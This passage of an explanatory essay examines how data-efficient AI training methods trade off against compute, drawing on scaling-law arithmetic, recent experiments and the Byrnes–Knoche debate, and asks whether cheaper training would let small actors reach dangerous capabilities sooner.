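| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

The program does best at fast games that reward good reactions every few seconds. In Private Eye, the player has to search a large map and may go a long time without scoring, so a program that acts at random gets almost no sign of what to do, while a person can guess from the pictures. The human tester beats every deep-learning program in the comparison on nine of the games, including Private Eye. The 26 games exclude Montezuma's Revenge, which is notorious for the same difficulty.

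These results fit Knoche's account fairly well. The program, which starts with no prior knowledge, learns as quickly as a person in games where prior knowledge helps little and fails in games where it helps a lot. The results also weaken the claim that artificial networks are inherently slow learners. But very few real tasks are as simple as an Atari game, which has a handful of possible actions and shows a score on the screen.

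Dreamer 4 (2025) applies the idea to a richer world. In the game Minecraft, players must gather materials and make a long series of tools before they can mine a diamond. The developers trained Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and never let it play the game during training. The system learned to generate realistic video of what would happen after each action, then practised inside its own simulation. It became the first program to find diamonds after learning only from recordings, and it clearly outperformed earlier programs that had used a hundred times more data. When it had mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, it still learned most of what it could learn about the effects of actions from the full records.

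This result is relevant to skills beyond games, because unlabelled video is plentiful and records of exactly what someone did are rare. Still, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, far longer than a beginner needs to learn the game. Nobody has yet built a simulator that covers the range of tasks people give language models. A program can learn the physics of Minecraft from video, but to practise negotiating a contract in simulation, it would need a good model of how lawyers behave.

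### Who is trying to close the gap

Two companies have made the problem their main business. Flapping Airplanes raised its $180 million in January 2026 from the investors GV, Sequoia and Index, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. It estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. Dividing the number of tokens a frontier model learns from by the number a person does gives about the same range, so Knoche's objections apply to this estimate too. The company is considering changes to the most basic parts of training, including new loss functions (the formulas that measure a model's errors) and possibly a replacement for gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce those errors). For now it is concentrating on research, and it mentions robotics, retail and science as possible uses.

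Jerry Tworek, the founder of Core Automation, wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience after their release. The Decoder reports, citing The Information, that he was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion. A hundredfold reduction would bring twenty trillion tokens down to 200 billion, still a thousand times what a person takes in by adulthood, so most of the raw gap would remain even if the company met its goal.

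Tworek says he left OpenAI because research of this kind was no longer a priority there. Patel says the large developers plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. There is already a small example of such work. Yang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University, say that an AI system called Qiushi Engine carried out the research behind their leading BabyLM model on its own, from reading the literature to designing and running experiments. The overall score rose from 42.02 for its first leading model to 42.25 for its second.

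Universities do much of the remaining work and make it public. The 2025 BabyLM competition received 32 models from 15 participants, most of them in Europe, and required entrants to upload their models for anyone to download.

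## Does learning from less data also take less computing power?

A method that learns from less data helps a small actor only if the actor can pay for the computing. Engineers usually estimate the compute for a training run as *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) gives this formula. For each token, training takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

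DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. The formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for that training run. If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly 40% of its rated peak, the run would take about 410,000 chip-hours and cost $1.1 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. If a new method reached the same performance with a tenth of the tokens, and the model read each token once, the cost would fall to about $110,000, which many more groups could afford.

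But *D* counts a token every time the model reads it. A developer who has a tenth of the text and trains on it ten times pays the full $1.1 million, and pays more if they also train a larger model or several models. The effect on compute therefore depends on how a method saves data.

### Replacing data with a larger model

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, a larger model (*N*) can make up for only a limited amount of missing data (*D*). At the best balance of size and data for a given amount of compute, making the model 1% larger means training on 1% fewer tokens, and the two effects on the loss *L* cancel. Starting from that balance, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed for the same loss by a factor of only (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

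With DeepMind's constants, this maximum saving is about 8.5, but the constants are slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from a published chart and found that the formula with DeepMind's constants fitted them badly. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the constants too much. The corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, lower the maximum saving to 7.1. Another fit to the Chinchilla data, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), gives α ≈ 0.351 and β ≈ 0.459, for a maximum saving of 6.2.

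Nobody can train an infinitely large model, so it is more useful to know how much compute a smaller saving in data requires. To reach the same error with *r* times less data, the model has to be *n* times larger, where *n*^(−α) = 1 + (α/β)(1 − *r*^β). This multiplies the compute by *n*/*r*. The table gives the results for the corrected constants.

| Data saving | Increase in model size | Increase in training compute |
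|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 6 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 17 times | 4 times |
| 5 times | 62 times | 12 times |
| 6 times | 450 times | 75 times |
| 7 times | 240,000 times | 35,000 times |

Halving the data adds little to the cost. Using a fifth of the data would raise the cost of the Chinchilla training run from $1.1 million to about $14 million, and the resulting model would cost 62 times as much to run. A company with plenty of chips might accept that, but it doesn't help a small actor that lacks both data and chips. The bottom rows are only illustrations, because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* found that the Chinchilla formula is poor at predicting the error of large training runs from small ones, and gets worse as the difference in compute grows.

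### Getting more from the same text

The Chinchilla formula describes models trained in the standard way. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the experiment with 200 million tokens, shows that standard training works badly when text is scarce. A model that is trained on the same text too many times, or has too many parameters, starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting new text. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

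The researchers fixed this mainly with weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then did consistently better, and the part of the error that depends on size fell in proportion to *N*^−1.02, compared with *N*^−0.34 in the Chinchilla law. Doubling the size therefore halved that part of the error, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts a cut of about a fifth. Better training can make extra parameters much more useful, so the table above probably overstates how much computing power a developer who uses these methods would need.

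Ensembling, which combines the predictions of separately trained models, helped even more. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each beat the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation is that a text contains many clues to what comes next, and a single model tends to rely on a few, while separately trained models rely on different ones.

The 5.17-fold saving in this experiment is an estimate for infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters and matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times less data. At the paper's usual settings for ensembles, each model would go through the 200 million tokens 16 times, so training one would take about 6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^8 × 16 = 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and training all five about 1.3 × 10^20. A developer with 3.75 times as much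 text could instead train one model of between 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters in the standard way, with four passes through 750 million tokens. That would take between 1.1 × 10^19 and 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The ensemble therefore needs about 5 to 12 times as much compute to get the same result from 3.75 times less data.

At this scale the difference is trivial, since training the five models would cost about $260 on rented H100s. It becomes substantial for more useful models, which need more text and must be larger themselves. If a group had 20 billion tokens and made its models a hundred times larger to match, the ensemble would cost about $2.6 million. If the saving held at that scale, the ensemble would perform like a model trained on 75 billion tokens. Ordinary training on 75 billion tokens would cost between $200,000 and $500,000, and anyone can download that much general web text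 for free. FineWeb, one such collection, holds trillions of tokens. The ensemble therefore makes sense for a small actor only if the extra text doesn't exist or the actor can't get it.

Distilling such a group into one small model reduces the computing power needed to run it, but not the computing power needed to create it. Developers still have to train every member of the group, generate text with them and train another model on a mixture of the real and generated text.

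#### A contest with almost no limit on compute

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to train a language model on 100 million tokens of FineWeb and get the lowest error on text it has not seen. One track has almost no limit on compute. On 19 March, Q Labs announced that a combination of models totalling 18 billion parameters had matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens, ten times as much data. The entry also sent each token through the same middle layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

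The record run took about 44 hours on 16 H100s, or roughly $1,900 at the rate used above. The standard model takes 30 seconds on eight H100s to go once through the 100 million tokens. If its training time grew in proportion to the text, a billion tokens would take five minutes and cost less than $2. By this arithmetic, using a tenth of the data took about a thousand times as much compute. The ratio would be smaller if the standard model had to be larger to make good use of a billion tokens.

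*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Q Labs and Princeton, already reduces this computing power by not training every model in the group from scratch. The method starts with one or more models and repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the parameters. Raising the rate moves the model away from its current solution, and lowering it lets the model settle into a new one. The method saves a copy at the end of each cycle. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before it, so later copies tend to improve. The method then uses a small amount of separate text to set how much weight each copy gets when they predict together. The weighting favours copies that correct one another's errors, even if some do worse alone.

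Mandal and colleagues compared this method with eight separately trained models of 1.8 billion parameters, each of which had made 32 passes through the text, for a total of 256. The new method matched them after about 56 passes, or 67 if it likewise combined only eight copies. It saves somewhat less compute than it saves passes, because the previous copy also has to process the text. Training beyond 256 passes brought little further benefit. The method was about 12 times as data-efficient as the standard model at 256 passes and about 12.9 times at 960.

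These results suggest that the computing power needed for a given data saving can fall quickly, while larger savings still take a lot of it. But the results come from tiny amounts of text, and Q Labs calls it an open question how the winning techniques behave at larger scales. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tested four amounts of text, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and found a saving of about five times at each. This suggests that the saving may hold as the amount of text grows, but frontier developers use more than ten thousand times as much text as the largest amount tested.

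Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from 2025, has been tested at a larger scale. The developer finds pairs of documents on similar subjects in a collection and trains a model to write one document in each pair when given the other. That model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the final model trains on a mixture of real and generated text. The generated documents may cover the same idea from a different angle, which gives the final model more to learn from than rereading the originals. In tests with models of three and six billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens, the method worked better than repeating the real text. It produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times more real text. The final training run processed the same number of tokens as the run with repeated text, but finding the pairs, training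 the extra model and generating the documents all took additional compute.

### Methods that save both

Some improvements reduce the need for both data and compute. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on artificial patterns before training them on language. The patterns came from neural cellular automata, programs that repeatedly update a grid of cells according to a local rule. Each sequence followed a different, randomly chosen rule, so the model had to work out the rule from earlier parts of the sequence to predict what came next. The researchers removed patterns that were too simple or too chaotic, which they judged roughly by how much a file-compression program could shrink them.

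After training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns, the models learned ordinary text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than models that started from nothing. Their final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was up to 6% lower. Training first on the patterns even helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. The models had apparently learned a general way to find and apply rules that also worked on language.

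A small actor could copy this method, since the patterns cost almost nothing to generate. But a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 would reduce the Chinchilla training cost only from $1.1 million to between $700,000 and $800,000. Contests to train a model as quickly as possible have produced other savings of this kind, and as Q Labs points out, using less data is one way to train faster. But a method that saves data by taking more time is no use in such a contest, however well it works. Commercial developers have had a similar incentive to pass over such methods, because general text has been cheap compared with chips.

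Knoche thinks developers will use up the improvements that save both data and compute, and that further savings in data will then increasingly require more compute. The language-model experiments support his view so far, though they can't show what would happen with an entirely different learning method.

The balance between data and compute may be better for a small actor who adapts an existing model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, researchers further trained Llama 3.2 3B, an open-weight model with about three billion parameters, on mathematics. Ordinary training on 73 billion tokens raised its average score on three mathematics tests from 24 to 39. Four copies that each trained repeatedly on 4 billion of those tokens scored 40 when combined. One pass by all four covers 16 billion tokens, so between four and five passes each would take as much compute as the ordinary run. By the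 formula, that much compute would cost about $2,500 to rent.

Adapting a model with far less data may therefore need little or no extra compute, and an individual could afford it. Lack of data is also more likely to be the obstacle in adaptation, because the base model already contains most of the expensive general learning. But four billion tokens is still about six million pages, and the experiment used mathematics, where text is plentiful, so it doesn't show that the same method would work in a field with only a few hundred useful documents.

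### Could one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes guesses that about one gaming card could train a human-level system, a far stronger claim than these experiments support. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls the idea of building superhuman AI with so little hardware "brain in a box in a basement".

Byrnes thinks the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, is mostly one general-purpose learning algorithm that begins with almost no knowledge and can learn anything from farming to computer science. He argues that the algorithm has to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome that has changed little since humans and chimpanzees separated. If evolution found such an algorithm, researchers might find it too, perhaps suddenly. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable breakthroughs rarely appear long after they first become possible, but he cites exceptions, including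 wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin.

Byrnes bases his hardware estimate mainly on how much the brain computes. In a report, Joe Carlsmith estimated that between 10^13 and 10^15 signals pass through the brain's synapses every second. Byrnes, in *thoughts on hardware compute requirements for agi*, narrows the range to between 10^13 and 10^14. He treats 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit on what a human-level system would need, and points out that an Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card can do 8.3 × 10^13. He also argues that the brain, despite having 100 trillion synapses, stores less than about 100 billion bits (about 12 gigabytes) of learned information, which would fit in the card's memory.

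These figures are for the brain's operations per second, but training requires enough computing for the whole process of learning. A brain that does 10^14 operations per second does about 10^23 in 30 years. One RTX 4090 running at full speed would take 36 years to do that many. If the brain does only 10^13 per second, the bottom of Byrnes's range, the card could do the equivalent of 20 years of learning in about two and a half years. One card could therefore complete the training in a practical time only if the lower estimates are right, or if the algorithm learns with less calculation than a growing person needs.

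*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, another essay on brains and AI, puts the total for 30 years of human learning at between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. A funded group could reach the lower estimate by renting a hundred H100s for thirty days, for roughly $200,000. Reaching the upper estimate would cost about $19 million. Even that is far less than frontier developers spend, which matters nearly as much for misuse as whether a single card would be enough. All of these calculations assume that someone has discovered the algorithm.

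They also assume that graphics chips can run it efficiently. A reader of Byrnes's hardware essay accepted 10^14 signals per second as a good middle estimate but objected that the signals are sparse, with only a few of the brain's connections active at once. Graphics chips are best at dense calculations, where they use each number they fetch from memory many times. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that 30 years of human learning involves moving between 10^23 and 10^25 bytes to and from memory. An RTX 4090 can move about 10^12 bytes per second, so moving even 10^23 bytes would take it roughly 3,000 years. A different program might move far less data, particularly if it could process many experiences at once, but counting operations alone can make the task look too easy.

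#### A reply, and Byrnes's answers

Knoche doubts that anyone will train a human-level system with less than a thousand times the computing power of today's best consumer graphics card. He accepts that programs such as EfficientZero V2 learn a game from little play, but they simulate many possible moves for each one they make. A system that learned about language, physics and other people this way would need a much larger simulator and much more practice in it. Training larger models or adding generated text also reduces the data needed but takes more computing power. Knoche sees no evidence for an undiscovered method that would cut both data and computing power by factors of thousands.

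In the comments under Knoche's essay, Byrnes replied that he based his hardware estimate mainly on how much the brain computes, not on people's ability to learn from little data. Most of his argument would therefore still hold if the gap in data were smaller than it looks. He also thinks a real gap remains after a fair comparison. His example is a program that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gets 30 hours of driving practice. If any known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive that way, he argued, someone would already have used it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

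Knoche agreed that some ideas are still missing but replied that they probably resemble known methods, though he said he might lack the imagination to see what other algorithms are possible. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

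They also disagreed about imagined practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, learned from about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes asked readers to suppose it had learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest. He would still count all 40 million, because imagined practice takes people time too, and while someone plays chess in their head, they learn little from what is around them. This favours Byrnes's view that the brain has a better algorithm, since a person has time for far fewer than 40 million games, real or imagined. It also means simulation alone would not bring the compute down to his estimate.

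Byrnes rejects his opponents' view that the brain is like an enormous language model and learns from little data because of its size. He accepts that the view is coherent, but he disagrees partly because brains keep learning throughout life and because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* countered that several quite different designs for language models perform about as well as the standard one without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that these designs might all share the same limitation.

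Neither side can yet settle the question by experiment. Byrnes shows that a large reduction in compute is physically plausible, but nobody has demonstrated an algorithm that achieves it. Knoche argues from the methods researchers know about, which are a weak guide to one they haven't found. His thousandfold figure would not by itself rule out misuse. A thousand RTX 5090s would cost about $9.4 million at October's US price, which is too much for nearly any individual but possible for a wealthy criminal organisation. However, Knoche means the figure as a minimum, and the true requirement could be far higher.

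### Running a finished model

Byrnes and Knoche disagree much less about the compute needed to run a trained human-level system. Knoche thinks such a system might run on a consumer graphics card even if training it required a data centre. He thinks it probably couldn't improve itself much further on that card, because continued learning would need far more computation than answering questions.

Running a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* FLOP per token and training it takes about 6*N*, so training on *D* tokens takes about as much computation as running the finished model on 3*D* tokens. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that means running it on 60 trillion. Someone who downloads the model and uses it for 100 million tokens, about 75 million words, does about one 600,000th of the computation that went into training it.

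Developers often use extra data to make small models more capable. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they train some small models on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio, because a small model is cheaper to run and fine-tune. A developer who saved data by making the model larger would leave users with a model that many of them couldn't run. Distillation could produce a smaller copy, but either the developer would have to do it before release or a user would need enough hardware to run the large model and train the copy.

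## Would the largest developers keep their lead?

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A better learning method might make costs fall faster. Pilz and colleagues analysed how falling costs affect actors with different budgets. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. It rises when chips get cheaper, so that each dollar buys more operations, and when algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance.

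### Who gets a dangerous capability, and when

Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors much like those in the earlier example about data, but with constant compute budgets. A large investor spends heavily to have the best models. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its products, spends a moderate amount and doesn't try to lead. A compute-limited actor, such as an individual or a small research collective, can spend very little. A model gains a dangerous "Capability X" when its performance passes a fixed level, which nobody can reach at first.

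As efficiency improves, a large investor, a secondary actor and an individual can all train better models. The large investor reaches a given capability threshold first because its budget always buys the highest performance. Further improvements let the secondary actor reach the same threshold, and eventually the individual too. By then the large investor has advanced further and may have found a new capability.

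If the cost of reaching a given performance falls by a factor of *g* every year, and the first model with Capability X cost *R* times what a follower can spend, the follower waits ln *R* / ln *g* years. Pilz and colleagues don't calculate this wait. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and better algorithms make each computation worth 2.8 times as much, so *g* is about 3.9. The table uses this value and assumes that the leader spent $200 million.

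| Follower's budget | Share of the leader's budget | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | One hundredth | 3.4 years |
| $200,000 (a hundred H100s for a month) | One thousandth | 5.1 years |
| $2,000 | One hundred-thousandth | 8.4 years |

A published method that cut the compute needed tenfold would shorten each wait by 1.7 years, and a thousandfold cut would let the group with $200,000 train such a model immediately. A method that saved data by using more compute, as most of the language-model experiments did, would not shorten these waits and would help only actors who had the chips but lacked the data.

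Until other actors catch up with the largest developers, defenders have time to prepare and better models than attackers have. According to Pilz and colleagues, that advantage is largest against individuals and smaller against authoritarian states or irresponsible companies, which could train models closer to the frontier. Defenders can lose that time if developers' tests miss a dangerous capability, because it may then become apparent only after release, when malicious users can find it too. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone who can run the model gets its capabilities without waiting.

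### Does everyone get the same methods?

These waits depend on a simplifying assumption that every actor benefits equally from each improvement, which Pilz and colleagues make but doubt holds in practice. Large developers can hire the researchers most likely to make advances, and they have commercial reasons to keep those advances secret. Some, including Google, Meta and Amazon, also design their own chips, which probably makes computing cheaper for them than for their customers.

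Pilz and colleagues suggest in their extended paper that even secret methods spread, now mainly through employees who change companies, along with leaks and independent discovery. Even without taking any documents, an employee who knows which approach worked can save a competitor many failed experiments. Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI to found Core Automation shows how easily expertise in this area can move. But such researchers usually join or start well-funded companies, so staff movement spreads methods among large developers much faster than it brings them to criminals.

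Theft could help a wider range of actors, depending on what the thief takes. Someone who steals a training method still has to pay for the training, so it is mainly useful to a rival company or a state. If the thief takes a finished model's parameters instead, they need only enough hardware to run it. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal parameters, and all of these have more resources than most small actors.

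Competitors can learn new methods most easily from publications, and they have already learned important ones this way. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described how it built its V3 model, whose final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures but notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's. Anyone could read about the methods, but repeating the training run would still take a hundred H800s about 3.2 years.

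Secrecy would therefore probably delay the spread of data-efficient methods but not prevent it. It would matter most after a sudden breakthrough, because one company could keep the whole improvement to itself for a while. If the gains came from many small improvements instead, a company would have to keep all of them secret to preserve the same advantage.

### Methods that work better at large scale

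Even a public method may be of little use to a small actor. Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements in language models into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. They measure each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute needed to reach a given level of performance without the improvement, divided by the compute needed with it. A gain of 2 means the improvement halves the compute needed.

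The study estimates from published results that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, gave a gain of 20 to 50, and it classifies the transformer as compute-dependent. Its compute-independent examples each gave a gain of less than 2. Josephson, who worked on the study, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods may account for about 99% of the total gain so far.

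The team also trained small models of two sizes on the same text for 50,000 steps. Multi-query attention saves memory by having parts of the attention layers share information, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The team expected both to work better in larger models. It expected layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal numbers in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens, to help models of any size.

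| Change to the model | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and faster attention code | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent methods substantially harmed the smaller model and barely harmed the larger one, which fits the prediction. But the experiment never showed them producing a gain, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The published numbers are also inconsistent, because both methods reached a lower error than the unmodified version in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. The supposedly compute-independent methods helped the smaller model more than the larger one, so an actor with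 little compute might benefit from them more than a large developer would.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

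The individual improvements were mostly small, and they overlapped. Their separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but together they gave only 7.9x. But the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a fairly high error, and 29 times as much at a lower error.

The other improvement that grew with scale was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. OpenAI's early research on the Kaplan scaling laws recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models. The later Chinchilla research showed that developers should increase data as fast as model size. Anyone can follow this advice for free, but it saves almost no compute in a small training run, because both methods divide compute in nearly the same way at that scale.

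Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale they use for notable models in 2023, and could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla recipe another 3.7, together 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only about 20-fold. They conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers far more than small ones, whose gains have been closer to those from better hardware.

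If algorithms helped small actors only as much as hardware does, the five-year wait in the earlier example would grow to about ten years. But 10^16 FLOP is an extremely small training run today. One RTX 4090 gaming card running at full speed could do about 20,000 times as much in a month. A hundred rented H100s could do about 10^23 FLOP in the same time, eight times the 2023 figure. So a funded group can already train at a scale where transformers have most of their advantage. The findings matter more for future methods, which may need even larger runs before they show an advantage.

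The factor of 352 is also uncertain. The researchers trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend becomes a large one when they extend it to much larger runs. They acknowledge that LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning, and they didn't test improvements in data. Whether the next data-efficient method would favour large developers therefore depends on how it works. Ensembles and very large models would, since they need extra compute, whereas pretraining on artificial patterns needs almost none.

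Scale also affects who discovers methods. A small laboratory might test a good idea, see no benefit and abandon it. Tom Davidson, another researcher, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can now afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s. This supports the idea that large companies will find most of the methods first, but it is weaker evidence about who can use a method once its discoverers have shown that it works.

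### Why cheap models might catch up

A lead in compute matters less if further improvements to a model stop making it more useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Software for recognising handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a company that spent a thousand times more on the problem now would gain almost nothing. Once the leader is near a ceiling, cheaper training helps only the developers who are further behind.

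*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* applies this reasoning to language models in general. By "meek" models, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson mean those with a small, fixed budget. They use a scaling law in which a model's error depends on its training compute *C*:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is the error that no model can avoid, like *E* in the Chinchilla law. The rest is avoidable error, which shrinks more and more slowly as compute grows. In the paper's example, two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One spends $1,000 on a new model every year. The other increases its budget 3.57-fold each year, matching the past growth of investment in the largest models. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The table uses the paper's formula.

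| Year | Leader's budget | Avoidable error, $1,000 model | Avoidable error, leader's model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

The leader's advantage in prediction error peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, even though its budget keeps growing. By year 15, it spends nearly 200 million times as much as the other developer, but its model is only slightly better at predicting text. In reality, investment would have to slow before long, because after 20 years the leader would need over $100 trillion for one model, and slower investment would narrow the gap further.

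Yet the ratio in the last column keeps growing, and on some tasks it matters more than the difference. A model that fails a tenth as often at each step completes about ten times as many steps, on average, before its first failure, so it can handle tasks about ten times as long. If failures per step fell in proportion to avoidable error, the leader could complete tasks seven times as long as the cheap model could in year 10, and 19 times as long in year 15.

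Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, develop this point into a general rule. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, as the success rate on a fixed task does at 100%, the gap between a leader and a follower eventually disappears, provided both keep gaining effective compute at some exponential rate. If the measure has no limit, as with the length of task a model can complete, the gap disappears only when performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. The team includes all three researchers who wrote *Meek Models*, and most of its members also worked on the study of algorithmic progress, so the two sides of this argument come largely from one group at MIT.

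Fogelson and colleagues treat scale-dependent methods as if the leader's compute were growing faster. On a measure with a limit, this can delay convergence but not prevent it. Secret methods have the same effect as long as some progress reaches everyone. But the rule describes the very long run and doesn't establish when convergence would happen. The leader's advantage may grow for years before it starts to shrink.

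How much a lead in capability matters for misuse depends on what limits the harm. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that reproducing a known software vulnerability, running a phishing campaign or guiding a beginner through key steps of a weapons project may each require a model only to pass a fixed threshold. Cheap models that passed it would be good enough for the task, even if the largest developers had better ones. In chess, for example, the best programs keep improving, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the human world champion. Better models could still help attackers in ways that have no obvious limit, such as hitting more targets, working faster and adapting better to active defenders.

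The forecast in *Meek Models* also assumes that both developers' models learn from the same distribution of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their conclusion holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, since such models can acquire skills that ordinary text doesn't contain. Private expert data would also give a leader's model knowledge that a follower couldn't get just by waiting for cheaper chips.

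The researchers' market data is mixed. Models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. But when the researchers compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew. Their theory predicts that people who only run models will catch up faster. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, a user can afford to run one ten times larger without paying for its training, which would have taken about a hundred times as much compute to do properly.

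### Would developers spend the savings?

An essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argues that better algorithms will probably increase spending on compute. The essay responds to predictions that DeepSeek's cheap training would reduce demand for chips. It estimates that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance has fallen about threefold each year, yet spending on compute has risen more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era.

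The essay gives two reasons why greater efficiency could raise spending on AI. First, when each dollar of training produces a better model, a very large training run becomes a better investment. Second, when AI services become cheaper and better, customers may use them in place of other things they pay for, including human labour, and total spending rises if this substitution is strong enough. The essay also describes how this growth could stop. Spending on computers grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then declined as a share of the economy, partly because people who already had a computer gained little from a second one. If customers became satisfied with existing AI, greater efficiency would mostly reduce costs.

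Efficiency and spending have grown together, but the figures don't establish that efficiency caused the spending. The argument is still plausible for data efficiency, because extra chips add little when a developer runs short of useful text. A method that extracts more from the same text makes those chips more useful, and the companies that already own the most chips can take advantage of it fastest.

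Higher spending by the leader also makes actors with fixed budgets wait longer for new capabilities. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. At the rate of progress assumed earlier, a capability that first appears in a model that costs 22 times as much takes about 2.3 years longer to reach an actor with a fixed budget. The leader's later spending doesn't change that wait, because the threshold for the capability stays the same.

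### How far behind the followers are

When a developer close behind the leaders releases its model's weights, others can get similar capabilities within months instead of years. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag has not been shrinking recently.

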